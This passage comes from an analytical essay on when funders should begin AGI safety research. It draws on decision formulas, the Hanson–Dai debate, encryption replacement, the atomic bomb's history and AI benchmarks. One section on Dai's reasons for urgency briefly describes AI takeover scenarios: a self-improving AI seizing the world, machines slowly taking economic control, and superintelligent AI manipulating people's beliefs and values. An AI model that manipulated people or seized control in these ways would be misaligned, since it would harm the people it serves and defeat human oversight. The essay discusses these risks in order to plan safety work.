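| 6,000 | 69% | 0.0018% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 83% | 0.0005% | 100% |

If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the relevant years, the funder should start about 6,000 researcher-years of work now and leave the rest for later. Any work beyond 20,000 researcher-years should wait even if she is sure AGI will arrive in those years. These thresholds depend on an invented starting value, but the proportions follow from the formula, so a sceptic who thinks early arrival is half as likely should start half as much work now. He should still start some, unless that amount is too small to achieve anything.

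The formula fails for some problems. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will predictably take 1,000 units of effort. The task can't be completed within the first 999 units, so the early workers have no special advantage. The problem may also be insoluble, so the funder should multiply the chance of success by the probability that a solution exists.

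The value of funding another researcher also depends on how many people already work on the problem. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, so a general grant to the field adds to a large total. A grant to study the treatment of digital minds, or another topic with very few specialists, could still pay for some of the most valuable researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt later considered whole research fields, which contain many problems of different difficulty. Returns would also diminish there if researchers solved the easier problems first.

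Early arrival also deserves more weight than its probability alone suggests, because if AGI comes soon, people will have had little time to work on safety and each unit of work will form a larger share of the total. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. By their median estimates, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely, but later arrival would receive ten times as much work. They also judged that current researchers could tell what work would be useful about 1.5 times as well for early arrival. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable. Forecasts have changed a lot since then, and on Ord's curve, arrival in the next twenty years is more likely than arrival in the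 fifty years after that.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A gain of 0.3 percentage points is not too small to act on, though some people will think it is, and that the argument succeeds only because V is so large. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and 0.3 points is thirty times that threshold. If 500 researchers produce the gain together, each accounts for about 6 in a million, which is below the threshold. But if each researcher ignored her share for that reason, nobody would do the work and the whole gain would be lost. People also act on even smaller chances. Drivers fasten their seat belts for trips on which the chance of a fatal crash is well below one in a million.

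The objection is much more serious if the funder makes V larger by counting everyone who might live in the next billion years. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. In the same way, a large enough V can justify any programme, however badly designed, whose q is above zero.

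Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have proved that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive implications: people should give up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of something enormous; they may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A funder doesn't have to settle this dispute if her programme passes the test when she counts only people alive today, as the $1 billion programme did. If it passes only when she includes trillions of future people, her decision depends on a principle that many careful people reject.

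Robin Hanson thought in 2019 that most work on AI risk was premature, but his argument did not rest on a low probability of early arrival. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he considers AI that arrives all at once, at an unpredictable moment, after an average wait of two hundred years. That implies a half percent chance of arrival each year, which he calls "pretty high" and a reason to do something. At that rate, the chance of arrival between years 5 and 12 is 3.4%, about a ninth of the figure from Ord's forecast.

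Hanson disputes that human-level AI will arrive suddenly. He argues that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, so if researchers are only halfway there after seventy years, they are very unlikely to cover the rest in the next five. He thought AI was at least a century away. In 2026, an expert panel with later AGI forecasts than Ord's or Kokotajlo's still gave it about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Hanson's reasoning about gradual progress could be sound even if he misjudged how much progress remained.

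Cotton-Barratt points out another obstacle to acting on small probabilities. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time later. He suspects that people neglect early arrival because of this embarrassment.

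### Other uses for the same people

A safety researcher could instead be working on pandemics or teaching physics, and that lost work is part of C. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson says he thinks this loss is large compared with what early work can achieve. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. They would know nothing useful about either and would be training students centuries before anyone needed them.

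Hanson still wants some people to study future AI problems, since somebody has to know enough to notice when the time comes. He says that ten people might be enough to think about these problems in general terms, and a hundred probably would be. He is more concerned about the far larger number of people who think seriously about the future and, in his view, spend too much of that time on AI. He would divide attention to the future roughly in proportion to the probability of each scenario, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". The logarithmic formula gives nearly the same rule, because the amount of work worth starting now is proportional to the arrival probability and to V. Hanson and the people he criticises could therefore use the same rule and disagree only about the values to put into it.

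Earlier in 2019, Hanson had debated the merits of waiting with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, in the comments on Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson argued that people who save their resources will have more of them later and will know better how to use them. Dai replied that this applies to money but not to researchers. If a researcher ignores AI safety this year, that does not add a researcher in 2030. A funder can invest her money, but when the danger becomes obvious, many other funders will be offering money too, and qualified people will still be scarce. If Dai is right, the $290 million in interest from the earlier example overstates what the funder gains by waiting, because each later dollar will do less good. Dai acknowledged that she could spend the money on something other than AI safety today, so funding safety research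 now would still mean giving up that benefit.

Hanson asked for a good argument that AGI was close enough to justify a lot of work. Dai said he knew of none and quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had estimated about a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Dai then asked him what probability would make substantial work worthwhile.

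On Christiano's figures, there is a 20% chance that postponing a ten-year programme by ten years would matter. Whether 20% is enough to justify starting depends on C/(qV), so two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about starting. To reject substantial work at 20%, Hanson would have had to think that early research was very unlikely to help or that its researchers had far better things to do. He did doubt that it would help much, because he expected most useful safety work to begin once people could examine actual systems.

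An individual's C may be very different from the field's average. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains her best option about half the time after she allows for the chance that AI arrives first. Her best option is often several times as good as the next one, so even a large discount may not change which one is best.

### Reasons for urgency that don't need short timelines

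Dai wrote his post in response to Hanson's claim that the main reason to worry about AI risk now was still "foom", a scenario in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world. Dai thought there were reasons for urgency even if many AI systems advanced together. The law might not protect human property from machines far more capable than any person. Control of the economy could change slowly by the machines' standards and still leave people too little time to solve the problem. He also worried that superintelligent AI could manipulate people's beliefs and values, leaving them unable to defend themselves without an equally capable AI on their side.

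Another of his reasons is that making an AI's goals safe is likely to make it more expensive to build and run. If the first human-level systems are unsafe but cheaper, developers of safe ones may never catch up. Safety researchers would then need to finish before those first systems go into use, even if the catastrophe came much later. For such work, T is the date of the first competitive systems, which could be years before AI becomes able to take over.

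In the comments, Dai argued that there could be reason to start now even if AGI were a century away. The safest approaches seemed to him to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century. In that case, a clear warning ten years before AGI would come far too late. He thought this possibility also justified looking now for equally safe approaches that don't require solving those problems.

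This argument should worry people who expect AGI late more than people who expect it soon. Ord's forecast gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within a hundred years, so a programme that needs the whole century will probably fail whenever it begins. Finding a quicker approach is more valuable to anyone who shares that forecast. Hanson was sceptical for a different reason. He doubted that solving the philosophical problems would help much. Dai asked why philosophy could not complement later work on real systems. It could, but only if it turns out to apply to those systems, and it has a lot of time to become irrelevant during a century-long programme.

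### How much depends on invented numbers

None of this gives a funder a value for q. Cotton-Barratt warned that explicit models "can be brittle", and his own survey is an example. Eight colleagues' estimates of how likely early arrival was relative to late arrival ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. Five estimated the ratio of total work, from 1.4 to 30, and five the advantage of seeing the near case more clearly, from 0.5 to 3. Work on early arrival comes out about an eighth as valuable as work on late arrival if the lowest answers are multiplied together, and about 150 times as valuable if the highest are. Any one colleague may not have given all the lowest or all the highest answers, but he found that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

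Instead of guessing q, a funder can calculate the break-even value below which she should wait. For the $1 billion programme, with a relevant probability of 30%, that value is $800 million divided by 30% of $40 trillion, or about 1 in 15,000. She then only has to judge whether the programme is more likely than that to avert a catastrophe. If the relevant probability is 3.4%, as with the constant risk Hanson described, the break-even value rises to about 1 in 1,700.

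This method works well when the answer is far from anything she finds plausible. If she thinks q could easily be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the calculation doesn't settle the matter, however precise it is. She could fund a smaller programme with a lower threshold, or pay for research that would narrow the range. The break-even also doesn't show whether a particular research proposal is any good, since a useless project has a q of zero regardless of when AGI arrives.

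### Mosca's rule for replacing encryption

Governments have had to make a similar decision about encryption. Much secure communication on the internet relies on systems such as RSA, which is safe only because nobody can factor very large numbers quickly enough. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer factor them quickly. No such computer is known to exist, but spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once one is built.

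Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple rule for deciding when to act. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. If x + y > z, even a replacement that starts today will come too late to protect everything. With x + y as the lead time D and z as the arrival time T, this is the case D > T. Suppose an agency's data must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes eight, and the computer arrives in fifteen. Anything the agency sends under the old encryption between years 5 and 8 will become readable too soon. Each further year of delay exposes another year of messages, so a late replacement still has considerable value.

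In 2015, Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA's widely used 2,048-bit keys by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. For work that needed eleven years, starting in 2020 instead of 2015 would therefore have added about 36 percentage points to the chance of finishing too late. That was ample reason to start in 2015, even though he thought the computer would probably not exist by 2026.

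The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacement algorithms in December 2016. It published its first finished standards in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. Some of that time went to finding bad candidates. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke one candidate, SIKE, in 62 minutes in 2022, long before any quantum computer could have threatened it. If NIST had started later and hurried, it might have adopted an algorithm that an ordinary computer could break.

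Meanwhile, the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed for the expected attack fell sharply. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, estimated that factoring one such integer would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the twentyfold reduction came from better methods, which anyone tracking only the size of existing machines would have missed.

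Gidney saw no way to reduce the number another tenfold without changing those assumptions. In 2026 *The Pinnacle Architecture* proposed a design with about 100,000 qubits. But *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that this design would take nearly a month to run and needs connections between qubits that are much harder to build.

The US government has brought forward the deadlines for protecting its most important systems against quantum computers. A May 2022 memo set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 (FedScoop, *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*). Under a June 2026 executive order, federal agencies must replace the methods that set up secret keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and the methods that verify digital signatures by the end of 2031. Other systems have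 until 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). At the end of October, NIST advised agencies on which systems to convert first (Coker 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

If agencies meet these dates, they will finish the work on the most important systems fourteen or fifteen years after NIST's call, and on the rest after nineteen. The algorithms took less than half of those nineteen years. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late", partly because adversaries can collect data now. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030 and banning them after 2035 because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

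Starting early on replacing encryption makes sense even at quite a low probability of early arrival, because the replacement will very likely work. Cryptographers know which attack they have to stop and can test new algorithms for years before anyone can carry it out, whereas AGI safety researchers do not know exactly what the dangerous system will be like. If the chance of success is 90% for new encryption and 1% for a safety programme, early arrival must be 90 times as probable to justify the safety programme at the same ratio of cost to stakes. The stakes with AGI may be large enough to make up the difference, but a funder who cites the encryption case as a precedent has to show that they are.

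## When the last breakthroughs come close together

AGI may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. If the necessary discoveries have come ten years apart on average and three are still missing, AGI looks about thirty years away. A funder whose safety programme takes five years might then wait until only one discovery is missing, expecting to have ten years left. But ten years is only an average, and if the last discovery takes two years, her programme will finish three years late.

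Stuart Russell has made arguments of this kind for over a decade. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, compared AI to nuclear physics, where a leading expert dismissed atomic power only hours before someone else had the idea that made it look possible. In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about his 2019 book, he says human-level AI is "several breakthroughs away" but that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". He lists four missing abilities: a real understanding of language, control over one's own thinking, learning that builds on existing knowledge, and long-term planning. In the book, he concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", as quoted in Human Journey's *Human Compatible*.

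In an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (*Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell*), Russell said that nobody could date the remaining breakthroughs in AI, because they had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". He compared them to a dozen breakthroughs that AI researchers had made over the previous sixty years, an average of one every five years. He expected a high rate in future because so many able people had joined the field.

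Language models have since made great progress on the first item in Russell's list, largely because developers trained bigger networks on more text. If the same approach produces the other missing abilities, their arrival may be easier to predict than he thought, and may also come sooner.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that after each breakthrough, researchers would still not know how many more they needed. He therefore expected AGI to still look distant to most of them even when the leading project needed only one more breakthrough.

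Russell claims only that a gap between breakthroughs can be short. Someone could also argue that the gaps tend to shrink towards the end, because each discovery attracts money and researchers and suggests where to look next. If so, starting safety research late is much riskier.

### A model of the remaining gaps

The simplest model treats each discovery as a random event. The gaps are independent and average m years, and the chance of a discovery next month does not depend on how long people have already waited. A programme that takes D years fails if all the remaining discoveries arrive within D years of its start. With x = D/m, the chances of failure are

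```
One discovery remaining:      1 − e^(−x)
Two discoveries remaining:    1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x)
Three discoveries remaining:  1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)
```

If the last gap comes three times as fast, because the previous discovery drew in effort, the first two formulas become

```
One discovery remaining:      1 − e^(−3x)
Two discoveries remaining:    1 − (3e^(−x) − e^(−3x))/2
```

For a five-year programme and gaps that average ten years, x is 0.5:

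| Discoveries remaining at the start | Chance of being too late | Chance if the last gap is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The risk of failure is 39% even though the average gap is twice as long as the safety programme, because a few very long gaps pull the average up. Half of all gaps last less than seven years. To keep the risk to 10% with one discovery remaining, the programme would have to take only about a year.

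In this model, careful observation doesn't help predict when a discovery will come. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls each time, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that one discovery is missing should still expect a ten-year wait the day before somebody makes it. Real research is more predictable because partial results accumulate and the people closest to a discovery can sometimes see it coming.

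The $1 billion programme described earlier had a start threshold of about 0.2%. Its funder should start when four discoveries are still missing, because waiting for the next one would raise her chance of being late by 1.3 percentage points. She would then be starting forty years before AGI on average. This result depends on her assumption that the programme has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1%, the threshold is about 2%, and she should start when three discoveries are missing, because waiting until only two are missing would add 7.6 points.

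This all assumes that she knows how many discoveries are missing, which nobody does. If she thinks each number from one to five is equally likely, a five-year programme that starts now has a 10% chance of being late. If she had assumed the middle value, three, she would have put the chance at 1.4%. Nearly four-fifths of the 10% comes from the case in which only one discovery remains, so asking experts how likely that case is would be more useful than asking for their best guess at the number. The number could also be zero, in which case developers would need only engineering and money to reach AGI.

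Progress on known obstacles doesn't establish how many discoveries remain. *Views on when AGI comes* criticises the argument that AGI could come at any time because the old obstacles are gone. That would follow if someone had a design for AGI and its one missing component had now arrived, but most people who argue this way don't have a design. This is a fair objection to confidence that AGI is near, but it gives a funder no reason to be confident that several discoveries remain.

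The model also assumes that researchers make the discoveries one after another. If they work on all the unsolved problems at once, and each takes ten years on average, the gaps between solutions grow longer towards the end. With three open problems, the first solution takes 3.3 years on average, the second another 5 and the last another 10. The chance of being too late with k problems open is then (1 − e^(−x))^k, or 39%, 15% and 6% for one, two and three problems. An earlier start helps less than in the table above, because solving several problems in parallel brings AGI closer.

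### The discoveries behind the atomic bomb

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how scientists in five countries pursued nuclear weapons during the Second World War. The main steps, starting with the particle that made a chain reaction conceivable, were these:

| Date | Step | Gap since previous step | Time left until the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1932 | James Chadwick discovers the neutron | – | 13 years 5 months |
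| September 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | 1 year 7 months | 11 years 10 months |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of uranium atoms | 5 years 3 months | 6 years 7 months |
| March 1939 | Physicists find that fission releases further neutrons | 3 months | 6 years 4 months |
| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimate that a bomb needs very little uranium-235 | 11 months | 5 years 5 months |
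| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first reactor | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 7 months |
| July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of a bomb | 2 years 7 months | – |

Russell's favourite example is the gap between Ernest Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Newspapers reported his wording slightly differently, and the prediction of "never" that Russell attributes to him in Ford's book is Russell's own summary. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, since firing charged particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning. The historian Richard Rhodes dates Szilard's idea to that day: if an element released two neutrons for each one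 it absorbed, the reactions would multiply.

Russell says the truth came "about 16 hours later". But Szilard knew of no element that could sustain the chain reaction he had in mind, and nobody ran a self-sustaining chain reaction for another nine years. A five-year safety programme that began on the day of his idea would have finished three months before the discovery of fission. An expert's objection can lose its force quickly, but a working technology can still arrive many years after the missing idea.

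The discovery of fission is better evidence that gaps are unpredictable. Fermi's team split uranium atoms in Rome in 1934, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested the nucleus might have broken into pieces, but she offered no proof and her suggestion had little influence. If somebody had followed it up, the longest gap in the table might have been one year instead of five.

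Before physicists learned of fission in January 1939, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord reports that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each thought of it independently within about a week. On 18 March, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published evidence that fission released extra neutrons, and on 22 April it published a measurement indicating that there were enough to sustain a chain reaction.

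A gap of three months followed one of sixty-three months. Chance could explain the difference. If two random gaps have the same average length, the first will be at least twenty-one times as long as the second in one case out of twenty-two. Three people independently had the same idea within a week, which is stronger evidence that one discovery can make the next much easier.

The later gaps were longer because the work had changed from what Ord calls "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, to "grind", the steady progress that money and less specialised labor can buy. Most of the American bomb programme's budget went on grind, with about two-thirds spent on building the facilities and only about 8% on all the scientific work. So the ideas came close together in 1939 and 1940, but the bomb still took more than five years.

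A five-year safety programme that began with the discovery of fission would have been ready nineteen months before the Trinity test. One that began with the estimate by Frisch and Peierls would have been ready five months before the test, and one that began with the first reactor would have been almost two and a half years late. These margins depended on politics. The US government spent only about $15 million on the work over three years, then more than a hundred times as much over the next three. An earlier commitment could have produced the bomb sooner, and without the war it would probably have come later.

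The table also makes the route look clearer than it was. A physicist who counted the missing steps in early 1939 would have left out plutonium, which nobody had yet produced, and implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium from all sides with explosives. American scientists made implosion a priority only after they learned that plutonium would fizzle in a simpler bomb. British and German scientists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and the Germans never corrected the mistake. Hidden steps and errors like these lengthen the wait. But Ord points out that either uranium-235 or plutonium would work in a bomb, so one missing step did not have to delay the whole project.

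### What Fermi and Bohr expected in 1939

Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Later retellings describe Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which is the same estimate but makes the danger easier to dismiss. Within weeks of the conversation, experiments in New York and Paris had found the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction, and less than four years later Fermi was running the first reactor.

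Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical because of the industrial effort it would take. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that bomb-makers needed, and separating it is extremely laborious. Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could do it without turning the United States into "one huge factory". At its peak, the American bomb project took up about 0.4% of the country's GDP and employed one in five hundred of its workers. When Bohr saw the project, he joked that he had been right. He had identified the main obstacle but greatly overestimated its size.

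Estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need changed even faster. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, who worked with Joliot-Curie, published a figure of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflects neutrons back. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls instead considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and arrived at "something like a pound or two", tens of thousands of times less. They sent the result to the British government in a secret memorandum. Their estimate was too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but an aircraft could still carry that much.

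These forecasts do not show that experts always expect a technology too late. A 10% forecast can be sensible even if the unlikely event happens, and Fermi's doubts are famous because the bomb worked. Experts were sometimes too optimistic as well. A 1941 British report put the cost of a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million, and Ord finds that the Americans spent over forty times as much. But a planner in 1939 who waited until Fermi thought a chain reaction likely would have gained only a few weeks of extra certainty, and one who waited for Bohr's industrial objection to disappear would have lost years.

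### Pausing after the last discovery

Ord thinks safety research has to happen alongside AI research, because a developer that paused to do it after the last discovery would have almost no time before rivals learned its key ideas. The Soviet Union obtained a summary of the secret British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw it, and later collected thousands of pages on bomb design. Ord expects that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, would lose its key ideas to rivals within two months to two years.

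The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. Ord cites estimates that espionage saved it only one or two years, because a country that has stolen a design must still build reactors and find uranium. A leading AI company's head start would depend on what its rivals still lack when the idea leaks. A competitor that already has enough computing power and engineers could catch up much faster than Soviet physicists did.

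Safety work that starts this late still has stages that must be done one after another, and *“Endgame safety” for AGI* points out that hiring very quickly means accepting less competent people. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* guesses that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5–1% of the future. Another replies that it would probably do harm. Whoever is right, anyone planning to do five years of work in this period needs some reason to think it will last five years.

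### Progress in many small steps

The breakthrough argument is much weaker if AGI needs a hundred modest improvements and no great discovery. Robin Hanson expects progress of this kind. Small delays and small surprises then partly cancel, so the total time is easier to predict. If the work consists of n independent steps with an average total of M years, and each step is as random as the gaps in the model above, the standard deviation of the total is M/√n. Relative to the average, the uncertainty is

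```
standard deviation / average = 1/√n
```

A hundred steps therefore leave a tenth as much relative uncertainty as one. Here is what this means for a five-year programme that starts when AGI is ten years away on average:

| Steps remaining | Average length of a step | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 39% |
| 2 | 5 years | 7.1 years | 26% |
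| 5 | 2 years | 4.5 years | 11% |
| 10 | 1 year | 3.2 years | 3% |
| 20 | 6 months | 2.2 years | 0.3% |

Two people can agree that AGI is ten years away on average, yet one can reasonably see a 39% chance that safety research will be late and the other a 3% chance. Someone who expects progress in small steps can also watch those steps happen and start the research while enough of them remain.

This reassurance depends on the steps being independent. A surge in funding, a large increase in computing power or AI that does AI research would speed up all the steps together, so the effects would not average out. If the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that all ten one-year steps will go three times as fast, her risk of being late rises from 3% to 21%. Almost all of that risk comes from the fast case, even though progress in that case is perfectly smooth.

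*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* likewise separates a sudden jump from progress that is fast but continuous. It argues that some AI safety researchers have become less confident of a sudden jump while keeping their other basic assumptions. The distinction matters less for choosing a start date than it does in most debates about AI, because a five-year programme would finish too late if AGI arrived in three years, whether through a jump or continuous progress.

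### A search for sudden jumps in history

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has looked for technologies that improved abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity grows by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

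*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead of where past progress would have put it. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. About 32% of the trends contained at least one jump of this size. The researchers had chosen trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so this figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

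On average, each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which gives any one trend about a 2% chance of a jump in the next twenty years. That figure understates a funder's risk of surprise, because the study ignored jumps of less than ten years, and a six-year jump is enough to ruin a plan to finish a five-year programme just in time.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counts fifteen trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, someone who sees a sudden advance should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old rate.

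Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not fly far enough to compete. Their speed and range improved for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 a plane flew the whole distance about four times as fast as the fastest liner. People could have predicted this from the range and speed of aircraft, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings.

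The most relevant jump came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly seven thousand years of progress. Grace suggests several possible causes: a new source of energy, an enormous investment, physicists' late realisation that a bomb was possible, and the minimum amount of material that a chain reaction requires. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warns against attributing the suddenness entirely to physics, since producing the uranium and plutonium was technological progress too. Another objects to explaining away historical jumps by choosing a convenient measure and period.

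Explosive power jumped in July 1945, but the people in charge of the project had been preparing for it for years. The jump was sudden for anyone who could see only finished weapons. AI Impacts finds no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first atomic bombs were so expensive.

Grace leaves open whether technologies with more parts progress more smoothly, as the formula for many small steps would suggest. She finds the idea intuitive, but the eight trends closest to basic physics, where one might expect few parts and many jumps, were not especially jumpy. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, though she notes that this is a small sample.

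### Reasons AGI might be different

AI Impacts considered eleven arguments for a large jump near AGI in an earlier review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It found none of them convincing but called the question open. The review started from an "extremely low base rate" of jumps in technology. Grace later wrote that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The review's starting point was therefore somewhat too sceptical, but correcting it doesn't make any particular argument convincing.

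Intelligence may depend on a single simple method, so that finding it would produce a huge advance at once. AI Impacts is unconvinced, because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would change its view if there were strong reasons to think intelligence unusually simple, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on. The review says that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate events, but that the argument would deserve serious attention if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts rest partly on one. These forecasts are uncertain, but the argument can no longer be dismissed for lacking numbers. They are evidence for fast progress rather than for a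 single large jump, since a feedback loop can be fast without one.

A third argument is that AGI might not need the years of building that followed the nuclear discoveries. Finding and training an AGI would take much more computing power than running one, so whoever succeeded would already have enough machines to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts replies that each copy would only replace slightly worse software, as happens when a company releases a better audio player. This reply is convincing if the previous systems are nearly as good. But if the last discovery supplies an ability that earlier systems lacked altogether, the copies would do work that no software did before, and there might be no delay like the years it took to build the bomb factories. A funder who relies on the nuclear timetable should therefore leave most of those years out of her estimate.

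### Epoch's index and ARC-AGI-3

Two recent measurements of AI give very different impressions of how smoothly it is improving. The first is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and its earlier data. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Epoch later estimated 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year.

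The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.5% as the best score of any leading AI model when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores.

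Both patterns can come from the same underlying progress. If solving a game takes ten correct decisions in a row, a system that gets each decision right 60% of the time will solve 0.6% of games, and one that gets each decision right 95% of the time will solve 60%. ARC Prize doesn't calculate its scores this way, but many difficult tasks require many correct steps in a row, so a moderate improvement in reliability can look like a breakthrough. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is therefore weak evidence that anybody made a new discovery between March and September.

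Astra's result is much better evidence of how quickly an apparent weakness can disappear than of AGI. In March, leading AI models seemed almost entirely unable to learn an unfamiliar game. Within six months the best model could do most of it, and hardly any safety programme could have gone from first funding to use in that time. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and a high score on a set of games doesn't show how well the ability carries over to other work.

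Epoch's index is more useful for judging the general pace. It averages over many tests, so a leap on one of them barely moves it, and it stayed on trend while the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply. This is consistent with progress coming in many small steps. But progress in Epoch's data also sped up in 2024, so anyone who had extrapolated the earlier rate would have predicted too little. Nobody knows which score corresponds to AGI, or whether the benchmarks test every ability that AGI needs. The index could rise by 15 points a year for a decade while AI still lacked one essential ability, or the last missing ability could arrive next year without any change in the trend beforehand.

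A funder can use the index to estimate when AGI would arrive if progress stays smooth, but she shouldn't rely on having that long. If her argument for waiting is that AI still can't do some particular thing, she should ask what happens to her programme if AI can do it six months from now.

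## What early action on nuclear risk achieved

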